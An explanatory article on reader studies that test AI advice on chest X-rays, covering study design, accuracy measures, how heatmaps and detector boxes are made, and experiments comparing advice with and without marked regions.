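# Local explanations and heatmaps in chest radiograph reader studies

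## How a chest radiograph reader study tests AI advice

A reader study is an experiment in which several physicians, the readers, interpret a fixed set of medical images for which the researchers already know the correct answers. Radiologists have long used these studies to compare imaging techniques. More recently, researchers have used them to test artificial intelligence (AI) systems that advise physicians on chest X-rays, and some of these studies vary how the system explains its advice. The system may give only a label, such as "pneumonia", or it may also show where the finding is on the image, using a box, an outline or a heatmap (a colour overlay that shows how strongly each area affects the system's output). Any such display of location is a *marked region*, and advice without one is *unmarked*. A marked region is the usual form of *local explanation*, which is an explanation of one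 prediction on one image.

Seeing the marked region might help a physician confirm good advice and catch bad advice, but it might also make bad advice more convincing. Whether researchers can tell these effects apart depends on the study's design.

### The image and the people who read it

A chest radiograph, or chest X-ray, is an image made by passing X-rays through the body to a detector. Air-filled lung stops few X-rays and appears dark, while bone, the heart and fluid stop more and appear pale. Pneumonia typically shows as a pale patch in dark lung, a nodule as a small pale spot, and a pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) as a dark rim with no lung markings in it. Because the image flattens the full depth of the chest, a rib or the heart can hide a nodule, and overlapping ribs can look like one.

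Most errors in radiology are perceptual, meaning that the radiologist does not pick out an abnormality that is visible in hindsight. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* puts these at 60–80% of the total. The rest are cognitive errors, in which the radiologist sees the abnormality but misjudges what it means. Known blind spots in the chest include the top of the lung, the areas around the lung roots and the aorta, and the bones (*Diagnostic error and bias in the department of radiology*). Finding one abnormality also raises the chance of missing the next, an effect called "satisfaction of search"; the experiment in *Satisfaction of search* linked misses of a second target to readers ending their search early. A box on the image could plausibly help a lot when the reader has overlooked a spot, but its effect is less obvious when the reader has seen the spot and thinks it is harmless.

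Radiologists are the *task experts* in these reader studies, but someone else often reads a chest radiograph first. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, point out that hospital physicians without radiology training often read X-rays on night and weekend shifts without a radiology report. These physicians, who mostly work in internal medicine and emergency medicine, are the *task non-experts*.

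*Interpretation of Thoracic Radiography Shows Large Discrepancies* compared how board-certified radiologists, radiology residents and residents from other specialties read the same emergency radiographs. The researchers counted a finding as missed by a resident group if at least one board-certified radiologist reported it and nobody in that group did. Radiology residents missed roughly 20–30% of effusions (fluid around the lung), pneumonias and pneumothoraces. Residents from other specialties missed more of every condition, although the difference was smaller for suspicious nodules. This count is harsh because it treats a single board-certified radiologist's report as the truth.

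### From choosing cases to scoring answers

In a reader study, physicians perform a task that has a right answer. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States*, a paper on how the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) assesses such products, distinguishes reader studies, in which readers give an objective interpretation of images for a specified clinical task, from surveys of whether they like the software.

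Researchers start by choosing cases. Most radiographs in an ordinary clinic show no cancer, so a random sample would contain very few positives, and researchers usually enrich the set with more of them. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) used 90 frontal radiographs, half of them from patients with lung cancer. Other researchers enrich for difficulty. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) worked with veterinary radiologists and deliberately picked X-rays of dogs on which earlier experts had disagreed. Selecting cases in these ways makes the raw scores a poor guide to how physicians perform in practice. But the experiments are meant to compare two ways of showing the same advice, and the selection distorts that comparison less.

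Researchers next need a reference standard, the answer that counts as correct. Bernstein's team had a strong one. Every positive patient had a CT scan within two weeks of the radiograph and a biopsy that confirmed cancer, and every negative patient had a CT scan with no nodule or mass. More often, researchers ask a panel. Fogliato's team had 10 to 13 radiologists label each image and counted a finding as present when at least half of them had reported it. In a 2025 review of cancer imaging, *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, twelve studies relied on group consensus and one on a single senior reader, while others used the tissue or clinical diagnosis made at the time. The choice matters particularly for chest radiographs because a CT scan shows what lies behind the heart, while a panel looking at the same radiograph as the readers can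 miss the same lesions they do. A reader who spots a lesion the panel missed is then marked wrong.

Some researchers use advice from a real model. Others write the advice themselves and tell readers that it comes from an AI, as Bernstein's team did. Atalay chose the output for every image, making the advice right in 78 cases and wrong in 12. Simulated advice lets researchers decide which cases go wrong and keep the errors identical from one display to the next, but the invented errors may not resemble those of a real system. *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024) took a middle course, using a real network's predictions on 24 chest X-rays but hand-picking the images so that a third of the predictions were wrong.

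Finally, the readers answer and the researchers score their answers. Bernstein's readers answered yes or no to whether the patient needed a follow-up CT. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024), readers gave a probability from 0 to 100 for each of 15 conditions, and the researchers measured its distance from a reference probability. As Bernstein's team acknowledge, a reader can say "yes" to a cancer case while looking at the wrong spot, and a yes/no score for the whole image will not show the error.

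### Sensitivity, specificity and balanced accuracy

Three measures recur throughout this literature. Take an invented reader who judges 100 radiographs, 20 with disease and 80 without:

| | Reader answers "disease" | Reader answers "no disease" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease present | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Disease absent | 8 | 72 | 80 |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased images that the reader judges correctly, here 15/20 = 75%. Specificity is the share of healthy images that the reader judges correctly, here 72/80 = 90%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two, 82.5%. Plain accuracy is the share of all images that the reader judges correctly, here 87/100 = 87%.

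Plain accuracy can greatly overstate a reader's performance when disease is rare. In the medical experiment of *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), 7 of the 50 chest X-rays contained a lung lesion. A radiologist who answered "no lesion" every time would have been right on the other 43, for an accuracy of 86%, but would have had 0% sensitivity, 100% specificity, and 50% balanced accuracy, the same balanced accuracy expected from random guessing. It also helps to look at sensitivity and specificity separately, because advice that only makes readers more willing to call an image abnormal will raise sensitivity and lower specificity.

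### Who reads what, and when the advice appears

In a *fully crossed* design, every reader reads every case under every condition. Each physician serves as their own comparison, which controls for differences in skill, but readers may remember an image from an earlier reading. Researchers therefore leave a gap between readings, called the washout period. *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* describes at least a month as common practice. In the 2025 cancer review, the gaps ranged from one week to six months, and four studies had none because their readers revised their first answer once the AI output appeared.

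A washout period does not remove the effects of practice. Bernstein's readers went through the 90 radiographs four times, at least a month apart, always starting with the session without AI and ending with the session with boxes. The researchers put the boxes last because showing readers the location could influence any later session, but whatever the readers had learned about the cases or the task by then would also improve their results with boxes. Varying the order avoids this bias. *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting* had no formal washout but counterbalanced the order, so that for any case the assisted reading was as likely to come first as second.

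Alternatively, a study can randomise *between participants*, so that each physician sees only one version of the advice. This prevents impressions of one version from carrying over to the other, but the two groups may differ in skill, and the study needs many more physicians to average out that difference. Yu and colleagues analysed data from a mixed arrangement, in which 107 radiologists each read 30 cases with AI and 30 different cases without it, while another 33 read the same 60 cases under all conditions.

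Studies also differ in when the advice appears. It can be on the screen from the start (concurrent use) or appear after the reader has committed to a provisional answer (second-reader use). Brady, Allen and colleagues (2024), in *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology*, warn that the mode of use may affect how one should analyse relative performance. Fogliato's team tested the effect of timing by randomising 19 veterinary radiologists between the two modes. Those who answered first rarely changed their provisional diagnosis, and they agreed with the AI less than the other group did, whether it was right or wrong. They took no longer over the task. Those who saw the advice from the start gained only marginally in accuracy, even though the AI outperformed the readers, because they also adopted its mistakes. The study used dog X-rays and a small group of specialists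 at one company, but its result is a good reason not to assume that readers in a clinic will follow wrong advice at the rate measured in a study that used different timing.

### Four outcomes

The AI's advice can be right or wrong, and the reader's final answer can match it (*following*) or differ from it (*overruling*), which gives four outcomes. A reader who follows right advice is correct. Overruling right advice is an error called *under-reliance*, and following wrong advice is an error called *over-reliance*. A reader who overrules wrong advice is always correct in a yes/no task, but in an open diagnosis is correct only if their own answer is right.

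An overall accuracy figure combines all four. Yu and colleagues found that radiologists gained more from the AI when its predictions were closer to the truth, and that inaccurate predictions worsened their performance across all 15 conditions combined and on half of the individual conditions. A study's average results therefore depend heavily on how many AI errors the researchers included in the set of cases.

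There is a further catch. Ending with the AI's wrong answer is no proof that the AI caused it, because the reader might have made the same mistake alone. Bernstein's data show how much this can matter. On eight healthy cases that the sham AI called "abnormal", the radiologists asked for needless follow-up in 51.4% of readings without any AI and in 86.0% with unmarked advice that they believed would stay in the patient's file. So the follow rate was 86%, but the advice accounts for something like 35 points of it. On four cancers that the sham AI called "normal", the readers missed 2.7% without AI and 33.0% with it, and there nearly all of the over-reliance is the AI's doing. (The analysis covered five radiologists and a dozen wrong cases, so the figures are rough. The 95% confidence interval around the 51.4% runs from 19.4% to 82.3%.)

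The two sets of cases also differ in whether the AI's error can be marked on the image. Bernstein's team drew boxes only for "abnormal" results, because a "normal" result has nothing to put a box around. A box can point a reader to a false alarm, but a lesion the AI missed has no box, so any influence of the marks on whether the reader finds it must be indirect.

### Three comparisons, and the one that isolates location

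Studies of AI advice on chest radiographs make three different comparisons, and writers often run them together.

The standard study compares readers with and without AI. FDA submissions typically use this comparison, and the result bears on whether a hospital should buy the device. But it cannot separate the effect of bounding boxes from that of labels when readers see both. In *Validation of a Deep Learning Model for Detecting Chest Pathologies*, readers first worked unaided and a month later worked with both the AI's labels and its bounding boxes. If they improved, the improvement may have come from the labels alone.

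*Marked against unmarked advice* varies only whether the AI's advice marks a region on the radiograph. The AI's finding, its wording, the cases and the pattern of right and wrong answers stay the same.

In *one explanation against another*, one group gets, for example, a box, and the other gets a typical example image for the proposed diagnosis. Neither group gets the label alone.

Only a comparison of marked with unmarked advice isolates the effect of adding a location. Suppose readers are right on 70% of cases alone, 80% with a text label, 80% with the label plus a box, and 74% with the label plus an example image. Readers score ten points higher with the label and box than with no AI, but the label alone produces the same gain. They also score six points higher with the box than with the example image, but only because the example image lowers their accuracy. Someone who ran only one of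 these two comparisons could easily credit the box with the difference.

Even the right comparison has to separate cases where the advice was right from cases where it was wrong. If a mark only makes advice more persuasive, it will raise accuracy when the advice is right and lower it when the advice is wrong, and the average may hardly change. Detecting this also requires enough cases with wrong advice. *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* is unusual in allowing all three comparisons at once, since its conditions were no AI, an AI diagnosis alone, the diagnosis plus a heatmap, and the diagnosis plus four comparison images. But the AI was wrong on a third of the 24 images, which leaves only eight such cases for all the comparisons. The heatmap was also optional, so some readers in that condition may never have looked at one.

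### Eight cases with advice from "CHEST-AI" or "Dr. S. Johnson"

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, ran one of the larger experiments on wrong advice, with 138 radiologists and 127 internal and emergency medicine physicians in the United States and Canada. They used eight cases from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of chest radiographs. A panel of three radiologists proposed candidates, a senior radiologist helped decide the final eight and their findings and diagnoses, and six more radiologists checked that both the right and the wrong advice were plausible. Some cases were chosen to test known weak points in chest X-ray reading.

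Each physician saw all eight cases online, with a short clinical history, a viewer that could zoom and adjust contrast, and advice in the form of written findings and a primary diagnosis. For each physician, the researchers randomly picked two cases in which the advice gave a wrong diagnosis, with findings made up to support it. The diagnosis was correct in the other six. The advice was on the page from the start and was not marked as right or wrong.

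Human experts had written all of the advice, but one part of the experiment varied its stated source. Some physicians read that it came from CHEST-AI, a deep-learning model, and others that it came from Dr. S. Johnson, an experienced radiologist. Both descriptions claimed expert-level performance. The researchers randomly assigned each physician one label, because a physician who saw both might have adjusted their ratings to fit their attitude to AI.

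Radiologists rated the advice about half a point lower on a seven-point scale when they thought it came from an AI, while the internal and emergency medicine physicians' ratings showed no significant difference. The label did not significantly affect diagnostic accuracy in either group.

Radiologists performed 40.10% better with right advice than with wrong advice, and the other physicians performed 37.53% better. Among the radiologists, 27.54% followed the wrong advice both times, 28.26% overruled it both times, and about 44% followed it once and overruled it once. Among the internal and emergency medicine physicians, 41.73% followed it both times and 17.32% overruled it both times. More years of experience was associated with higher accuracy among radiologists, but no physician characteristic that the researchers measured significantly predicted who would follow the wrong advice. The cases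 were more informative. Two of those with a large gap between right and wrong advice involved abnormalities behind the heart and at the top of the lungs, areas that readers tend to overlook anyway.

Two features of the design limit what we can conclude from these numbers. The study had no group without advice, so some of the physicians who "followed" a wrong diagnosis might have reached it unaided, and Bernstein's false alarms suggest that this share can be large. Physicians who disagreed with a wrong diagnosis had to type in an alternative, but the researchers counted any disagreement as correct, whatever the physician typed. The reported accuracy under wrong advice is therefore an upper bound.

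The experiment is evidence that physicians of both kinds often fail to reject wrong written advice, and that calling the adviser an AI does little to change this. The advice included no marks on the images under either label, so the experiment makes none of the three comparisons above and doesn't show whether a box or an arrow would have made the errors easier or harder to catch. Gaube and colleagues reused the same eight cases in 2023 with arrows on some of the images, but that time all of the advice was correct.

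## How marked regions and example images are made

Software can derive a box on a chest radiograph from a heatmap, a neural network can output the box's coordinates directly, or a radiologist can draw the box to imitate an AI. These boxes look much the same to a reader, but what the reader can learn from one depends on how it was made. A box can show where an abnormality is without showing why the model reported it.

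### Heatmaps computed from a classifier

Many chest radiograph models are classifiers, which output a score for each finding but no location. To get a heatmap, researchers work back through the network to calculate which parts of the image raised the score. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced the most familiar method, gradient-weighted class activation mapping.

A convolutional network turns the image into stacks of small grids, called feature maps or channels. Each number in a grid records how strongly some learned pattern, perhaps an edge or a hazy texture, is present in that part of the image. Grad-CAM normally uses the last stack and works as follows:

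1. Calculate the gradient of the finding's score with respect to every number in every channel. The gradient measures how much the score would rise if that number rose slightly. Average the gradients within each channel to get one weight per channel.
2. Multiply each channel by its weight and add the channels together, cell by cell.
3. Keep the positive values and set the negative ones to zero.

In symbols, y is the score for the finding, Aₖ(i, j) is the value of channel k in row i and column j, and Z is the number of cells in the grid:

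αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

heatmap(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(i, j))

Take an invented network with two channels, each a 2×2 grid, and let y be its score for pneumonia:

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 1, gradients | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | **0.5** |
| Channel 2, gradients | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.4 | −0.2 | **−0.25** |
| Channel 1, values | 4 | 2 | 0 | 1 | |
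| Channel 2, values | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 | |
| 0.5 × channel 1 − 0.25 × channel 2 | 2 | 0.5 | −1 | 0 | |
| Heatmap | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | |

The top-left cell has the highest value. The bottom-left cell comes out at −1 because channel 2, which counts against pneumonia, is strong there, and the last step sets it to zero. Selvaraju and colleagues drop negative values because these probably belong to other classes, and their maps located objects less well without this step. However, this step also means the reader can't see evidence against the finding.

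Software then stretches the grid to the size of the radiograph and colours it, usually scaling the colours to the range of values in that map. The cell with the highest value turns red whether that value is 2 or 0.02, so a red patch in this kind of heatmap doesn't mean the model is confident.

Selvaraju's team worked with grids of 14×14 cells, and The Decoder's *Clinical AI* describes heatmaps of that size enlarged to fit radiographs of about 2000×2000 pixels. If the radiograph covers 40 cm, each cell is nearly 3 cm wide, and 3 cm is the usual upper size limit for a nodule. The smooth edge of the coloured patch comes from the enlargement and does not trace the edge of the lesion.

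A bright heatmap can't confirm a high score in one common type of network, which averages each channel over the image and then takes a weighted sum to get the score. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) explain why in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* Before negative values are removed, the heatmap's cells add up to the score minus a constant, all multiplied by a fixed factor, so the map is the score spread out over the image. A reader who sees "pneumonia, 90%" beside a bright patch may well count the same evidence twice.

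Researchers can also turn a heatmap into a box. Selvaraju's team kept every cell above 15% of the maximum and drew a box around the largest connected patch. In the invented example, that rule keeps both top cells, since 15% of 2 is 0.3, but a 50% cut-off would keep only the top-left cell and halve the box. Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, found that changing either the cut-off or the rule for drawing the box could alter a localisation score by more than most improvements reported for new methods.

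### Detectors and boxes drawn by hand

A detector outputs locations directly. Radiologists first draw boxes or outlines on a large set of training images, and training then penalises the network for misplacing a box as well as for naming the wrong finding. *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography*, an overview of the field, gives the example of VinDr-CXR, a dataset of 18,000 radiographs with boxes for 22 kinds of abnormality. *Improving disease classification performance and explainability of deep learning models in radiology* (Watanabe, Ketabi and colleagues, 2022) lists YOLO, Faster R-CNN and U-Net among the networks suited to localisation; researchers often use U-Net for outlines. Networks trained on locations generally find abnormalities more accurately than heatmaps from a classifier do, because they had marked locations to learn from.

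Each box or outline comes with a confidence score, and the software hides anything below a threshold. Hong, Hwang and colleagues (2023), in *Methods of Visualizing the Results of an Artificial-Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Detection System*, tested a commercial product, Lunit INSIGHT, that can display the same detections as an outline with the score printed beside it, as a heatmap, or as both. By default, it hides detections scoring under 15%. In its heatmap, red means a high confidence score and blue a low one. Someone used to Grad-CAM, where red marks only the highest values in the map, could easily misread it. Hong and colleagues also caution that the confidence score does not properly reflect the probability that the abnormality is there.

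Many reader studies use boxes that no software produced. Researchers simulating AI advice can have an expert draw them, as Bernstein's team did with their sham AI. Prinster and colleagues (2024) also simulated explanations when they compared marked regions with example images. Hand-drawn marks tend to be tidier than those from software, since a radiologist asked to box a non-existent nodule will pick something that looks like one. Results with hand-drawn boxes are fairly good evidence about detectors, whose boxes look similar, but weaker evidence about blurry heatmaps. Because no model produced the advice, the box cannot reveal a model's reasoning, so these studies measure how seeing a marked location affects the reader.

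### Example images

An example image is another patient's radiograph, shown next to the one the physician is reading. Software can retrieve it by converting every image in a library into a list of numbers (typically taken from a late layer of a network) and finding those whose numbers are closest to the new patient's. The physician then sees similar images with known diagnoses, which vary from patient to patient. Alternatively, someone chooses a typical image for each diagnosis in advance, and the physician sees the same pneumonia image whenever the AI proposes pneumonia. This typical image is a *global explanation*, one about how the system decides in general, although it explains the diagnosis at least as much as it explains the system.

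Either kind of example image could mislead a reader. Retrieved images are similar by the network's measure, which may reflect the patient's position or the X-ray machine as well as disease. A reader shown a typical image may assume that the model matched it to the patient's radiograph, which most systems don't do. The reader may also reject a correct diagnosis because the patient's pneumonia looks different from the example.

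*MedicalPatchNet* (Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues, 2026) describes networks that classify an image by comparing its regions with representative patches learned for each class and adding up the evidence. These patches are part of the calculation, so a reader who sees them learns something about how the model reached its output.

### Where the finding is and why the model reported it

A model can give the right answer for a bad reason. Wienholt and colleagues describe two well-known cases in which chest radiograph networks used the small metal "L" and "R" markers that show the patient's left and right, one to detect pneumonia and the other to detect COVID-19. A heatmap that highlighted the marker would be an excellent explanation of the output but useless for finding the pneumonia. Wienholt and colleagues add that a method that outlines an effusion correctly is still a poor explanation if the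 network based its output on something else.

To test an explanation, then, researchers have to look at the model as well as the radiograph. They can cover one patch of the image at a time, record how far the score falls, and check whether the heatmap is hottest where covering mattered most. Researchers call a map that passes *faithful*. Qiu's results show that faithfulness and accurate location can pull apart. Qiu built a method called PACE, which multiplies a classifier's heatmap by a second map showing how unusual each patch is compared with the same patch in 1,000 other radiographs. PACE matched radiologists' boxes better than two standard heatmaps and was less faithful to the classifier than either. That makes sense, because the second map brings in information that the classifier never used. (Qiu made the design choices on the same boxes used for scoring, so the size of PACE's advantage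 is uncertain.)

Wienholt's team tried to close the gap by changing the network. MedicalPatchNet cuts the radiograph into 64 squares, scores each one separately, and averages the scores. The map shows the same scores that go into the average, with squares that count against the finding in blue. MedicalPatchNet classified images almost as well as an ordinary network of the same type. Its area under the ROC curve, which summarizes how well a model ranks diseased images above healthy ones, was 0.907, compared with 0.908 for the ordinary network. The map shows which squares raised or lowered the score, but not whether a square scored highly because of a hazy patch, a rib or a tube.

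Heatmaps are often promoted as a way to catch errors, on the theory that a physician will notice when the model has used the wrong part of the image. Chapagai and colleagues tested a version of this theory. They trained two classifiers on radiographs from one American hospital and ran them there, at Stanford, and at two hospitals in Hanoi. For each finding a classifier flagged, they measured how concentrated the heatmap was on the chest by dividing the chest's share of the heat by its share of the image. An evenly spread map scores 1, and a map with 80% of its heat on a chest that fills half of the image scores 1.6.

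For the convolutional network, the typical value was between 1.55 and 1.67 at every site, whether the flag was right or wrong. In Hanoi, 56.6% of this network's flags were wrong. Keeping only the half with the highest confidence cut that to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the most chest-centred heatmaps cut it to 50.3%. At the training hospital, selecting by heatmap did slightly worse than keeping every flag. This is because a false alarm usually comes from something in the chest that resembles disease, so the heat is in the chest too.

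This is strong evidence that a heatmap isn't reassuring just because it falls on the lungs. It is weaker evidence about what a radiologist could do, since the measure can't distinguish the correct part of the lung from the wrong one, and the researchers ran no reader study. A radiologist might look at the hot spot, recognise a rib crossing, and dismiss the flag.

### Overlap and pointing accuracy

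One of two common ways to score an AI's mark against a radiologist's is *intersection over union*, which divides the area the two marks share by the total area they cover together. It runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical marks. Suppose a radiologist draws a 4 cm × 4 cm box around a lesion, and the AI's box is the same size but 1 cm too far to the right. They share 3 × 4 = 12 cm² and together cover 16 + 16 − 12 = 20 cm², so the intersection over union is 12/20 = 0.6.

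Now suppose the AI's box is 8 cm × 8 cm and contains the whole lesion. The shared area is 16 cm² and the total is 64 cm², so the score is 0.25. The oversized box scores less than half as much, though a physician would find the lesion with either box.

*Pointing accuracy*, or hit rate, uses only the hottest point of the map. A point inside the radiologist's mark is a hit, and the hit rate is hits divided by hits plus misses. The 8 cm box overlaps the lesion poorly, but its map still scores a hit if the hottest point falls on the lesion. Even a map that covers half the chest can get full credit this way.

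The size penalty greatly lowers the scores of real heatmaps. A box with n times the area of the radiologist's box can't score above 1/n, however well centred it is. In Qiu's tests, boxes from class activation mapping, the method Grad-CAM generalises, were typically 5.92 times the correct size, which limits the score to 0.17. Boxes from Grad-CAM were 2.8 times the correct size.

A model can also score well on both measures without using the image. An enlarged heart (cardiomegaly) is always in roughly the same place, so Qiu compared each method with boxes of the same size in arbitrary positions, such as the centre of the image. For cardiomegaly, a box in a fixed position got a perfect score, so including this finding inflates the average hit rate. On CheXlocalize, a benchmark from Stanford, the two standard heatmap methods beat the arbitrary boxes on only two of eight findings, while three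 radiologists who took the same test beat them on four to seven.

### CheXlocalize and later results

Saporta and colleagues published CheXlocalize in 2022, and it remains the usual reference point. According to Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*, the researchers tested seven widely used saliency methods (another name for heatmap methods) on ten findings, and all seven located the findings less well than radiologists did. The Decoder quoted Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the study's leaders, as saying that the maps were "not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions". His team suspected that enlarging such small grids was part of the problem.

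Gosai, Kavishwar and colleagues (2025) restate the main numbers in *Beyond Diagnosis* for nine of the findings, leaving out tubes and other devices. Two radiologists had drawn the reference outlines, and three others had marked the same images for comparison. The average hit rate was 59.9% for Grad-CAM and 80.1% for the three comparison radiologists. The 80.1% shows that radiologists also disagree about where a finding is, so 100% isn't a realistic target.

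More recent heatmap results are no better on the whole. Wienholt and colleagues report an average hit rate of 48.5% for MedicalPatchNet on CheXlocalize, against 37.6% for Grad-CAM. Their Grad-CAM figure is far below the original 59.9%, probably because they applied it to a different network. Chapagai and colleagues also found that Grad-CAM's hit rate depended on the network. On a subset of CheXlocalize, it hit 57.5% of findings with a convolutional network and 38.1% with a vision transformer, a newer design, while radiologists hit 88.8%. For the convolutional network, the rate ranged from 96.4% for cardiomegaly at the training hospital to 5.3% for pleural thickening (thickening of the lung's lining) in Hanoi. Grad-CAM's accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the network and the finding.

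General-purpose AI models can now give a location in words or coordinates. Gosai's team laid an 8×8 grid over each CheXlocalize radiograph, told the model which finding was present, and asked for the cell that best represented it. GPT-5, then newly released, averaged 49.7% accuracy, GPT-4 39.1%, and MedGemma, Google's medical model, 17.7%. Random choice would have scored 11.9%. GPT-4 beat GPT-5 on cardiomegaly, 89.1% to 72.0%, by consistently choosing cells in the middle of the image. Qiu's arbitrary boxes exploit the same shortcut. Most of GPT-5's misses were close or anatomically plausible. Only 6.3% of its answers were in anatomically impossible places, such as a pneumothorax in the shoulder. These models are now more than a year old, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones.

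Some report-writing systems attach a box on the image to each sentence that describes a finding. This makes a report easier to check, because the physician can go straight from "small left effusion" to the marked region. But either the sentence or the box can be wrong when the other is right, so they need to be scored separately. The model outputs both, so the box is no more a record of its reasoning than the sentence is.

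### How a display can fail

A display can fail in at least four ways, and reader studies rarely include all of them:

- **The label is right but the mark is in the wrong place.** At Stanford, when Chapagai's convolutional network correctly flagged a finding, the hottest point fell outside the radiologist's outline 31% of the time. For the vision transformer it was 85%. A reader who trusts the mark may look in the wrong place and dismiss a correct label, or agree with the label because of something harmless.
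- **The label is wrong but the place is plausible.** Examples include a box around two overlapping ribs with the label "nodule". In Hong's study, the commercial detector wrongly called 26 of 87 radiographs abnormal when they had no significant abnormality. This is the failure most likely to persuade, because the reader finds something real under the mark.
- **The AI misses a finding, so there is no mark.** Chapagai's convolutional network flagged about 1 of 121 Stanford radiographs with oedema (fluid in the lungs). The network still ranked images with oedema above the others fairly well, but its threshold, set at the first hospital, was far too high for the second. A mark elsewhere on the same image could make matters worse through satisfaction of search.
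- **The image is normal, so there is nothing to mark.** Software can still compute a Grad-CAM map for a finding that the model rejects, and with the usual colour scaling it will have a red patch somewhere. Detectors avoid this by leaving the image blank, but a blank image looks exactly the same when the detector has missed a cancer.

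## The same AI advice with and without a marked region

To compare marked with unmarked advice, Gaube and colleagues used arrows in 2023, Bernstein and colleagues used boxes, and Julian Senoner and colleagues used heatmaps in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*. In all three experiments, readers did better with the marks when the advice was right. Only the box and heatmap experiments included wrong advice, and their results for it went in opposite directions.

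| | Arrows | Heatmaps | Boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers analysed | 222 physicians, about half of them radiologists | 113 radiologists | 5 radiologists |
| Images analysed | 6 | 50 | 90 |
| Images with wrong advice | 0 | 5 | 12 |
| Advice without the mark | Written findings and a diagnosis | A score from 0 to 100 | "Normal" or "abnormal" |
| Source of the mark | A radiologist | Grad-CAM | A radiologist |
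| Who saw the mark | Every physician, on half of the cases | 52 of the 113 radiologists | Every radiologist, in the last session |

A mark added less new information for Gaube's physicians than for Senoner's or Bernstein's radiologists. Gaube's physicians read written findings, which can already direct a reader to the right part of the chest. Without a mark, Senoner's radiologists had only a number and Bernstein's had only a single word.

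### Arrows on correct advice

Gaube's team reused the eight cases from their 2021 experiment and again told some physicians that the advice came from CHEST-AI and others that it came from Dr. S. Johnson. This time, all of the advice was correct. A senior radiologist added arrows pointing to the area each diagnosis was based on, and each physician saw four randomly chosen cases with arrows and the other four without. The team said they chose arrows because commercial systems typically use them.

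The analysis excluded two cases. One was a normal radiograph, which had no abnormality for an arrow to mark, and the other was missing its arrows because of a technical fault. That left 1,332 answers on six cases.

The physicians said whether they agreed with the proposed diagnosis, and the researchers counted agreement as correct, even with a slight modification. Since the advice was always right, "accuracy" is the share of the advice that physicians followed. A physician who clicked "agree" every time without opening an image would have scored 100%. An arrow would raise this score whether it helped physicians see the pneumonia or only made the advice look more authoritative.

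Gaube and colleagues analysed the answers with a logistic regression, which models the odds of a correct answer. The odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so an 80% chance of being right means odds of 4. Arrows multiplied the odds by 2.30 (95% confidence interval 1.37 to 3.85, p = 0.002). The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if arrows had no effect.

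The odds ratio of 2.30 is the effect of the arrows for physicians who thought the advice came from Dr. Johnson, because the model includes a term that lets the effect of the arrows depend on the adviser's label. For those who thought it came from an AI, the odds ratio is 2.30 × 0.57 = 1.31.

The model's coefficients show what this means for an internal or emergency medicine physician who is new to practice and typical in other respects:

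| | Without arrows | With arrows |
|---|---|---|
| Told "Dr. S. Johnson" | odds 5.9, or 85% correct | odds 13.5, or 93% correct |
| Told "CHEST-AI" | odds 12.3, or 92% correct | odds 16.1, or 94% correct |

Arrows add about eight points when the advice is labeled as human and less than two when it is labeled as AI. The difference between the labels could easily be due to chance (p = 0.139). The effect under the AI label is also uncertain on its own. Because different physicians saw the two labels, the published intervals allow a rough estimate of the range around 1.31, which is about 0.8 to 2.2. The experiment is fairly good evidence that arrows help physicians accept correct advice, but much weaker evidence that they help when physicians believe the advice comes from an AI, which is the situation that matters for AI products.

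Gaube and colleagues emphasise that accuracy was highest when the advice had both arrows and the AI label, at 86.84% for the internal and emergency medicine physicians and 94.61% for the radiologists. This is compatible with the table because the AI label was associated with higher accuracy even without arrows, which left less room for the arrows to improve it.

The physicians also rated the advice on a seven-point scale that combined agreement, usefulness, trust and willingness to consult the adviser again. Arrows raised the rating by 0.24 points among internal and emergency medicine physicians (p = 0.011) and by 0.11 points among radiologists (p = 0.195). They changed physicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by only about 0.1 points in either group. The researchers had expected physicians to feel more confident once they could see what the advice referred to.

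### Did radiologists gain less than other physicians?

The paper's title, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, comes from splitting the results by specialty. Arrows raised accuracy by 5.66 percentage points among internal and emergency medicine physicians (p = 0.042) and by 3.41 points among radiologists (p = 0.120). Only the first gain is significant at the conventional 0.05 threshold, but this difference in significance doesn't show that arrows help non-radiologists more than radiologists.

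Each p-value comes from comparing one group's gain with zero. Showing that the groups differ requires comparing their gains with each other, and these are only 2.25 points apart. The p-values imply standard errors of roughly 2.8 points for the internal and emergency medicine physicians and 2.2 for the radiologists. Because the groups are made up of different people, the standard error of the difference is about √(2.8² + 2.2²), or 3.5 points. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 5 points in the radiologists' favour to 9 points in the other physicians' favour, so the radiologists may have gained less than the others, the same, or more.

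To test whether the effect of arrows varies with expertise, researchers usually add an interaction term to the regression. Gaube's main model has a term for expertise, which shows that radiologists were more accurate overall, but no interaction between arrows and expertise. It therefore estimates the same odds ratio for arrows in both groups.

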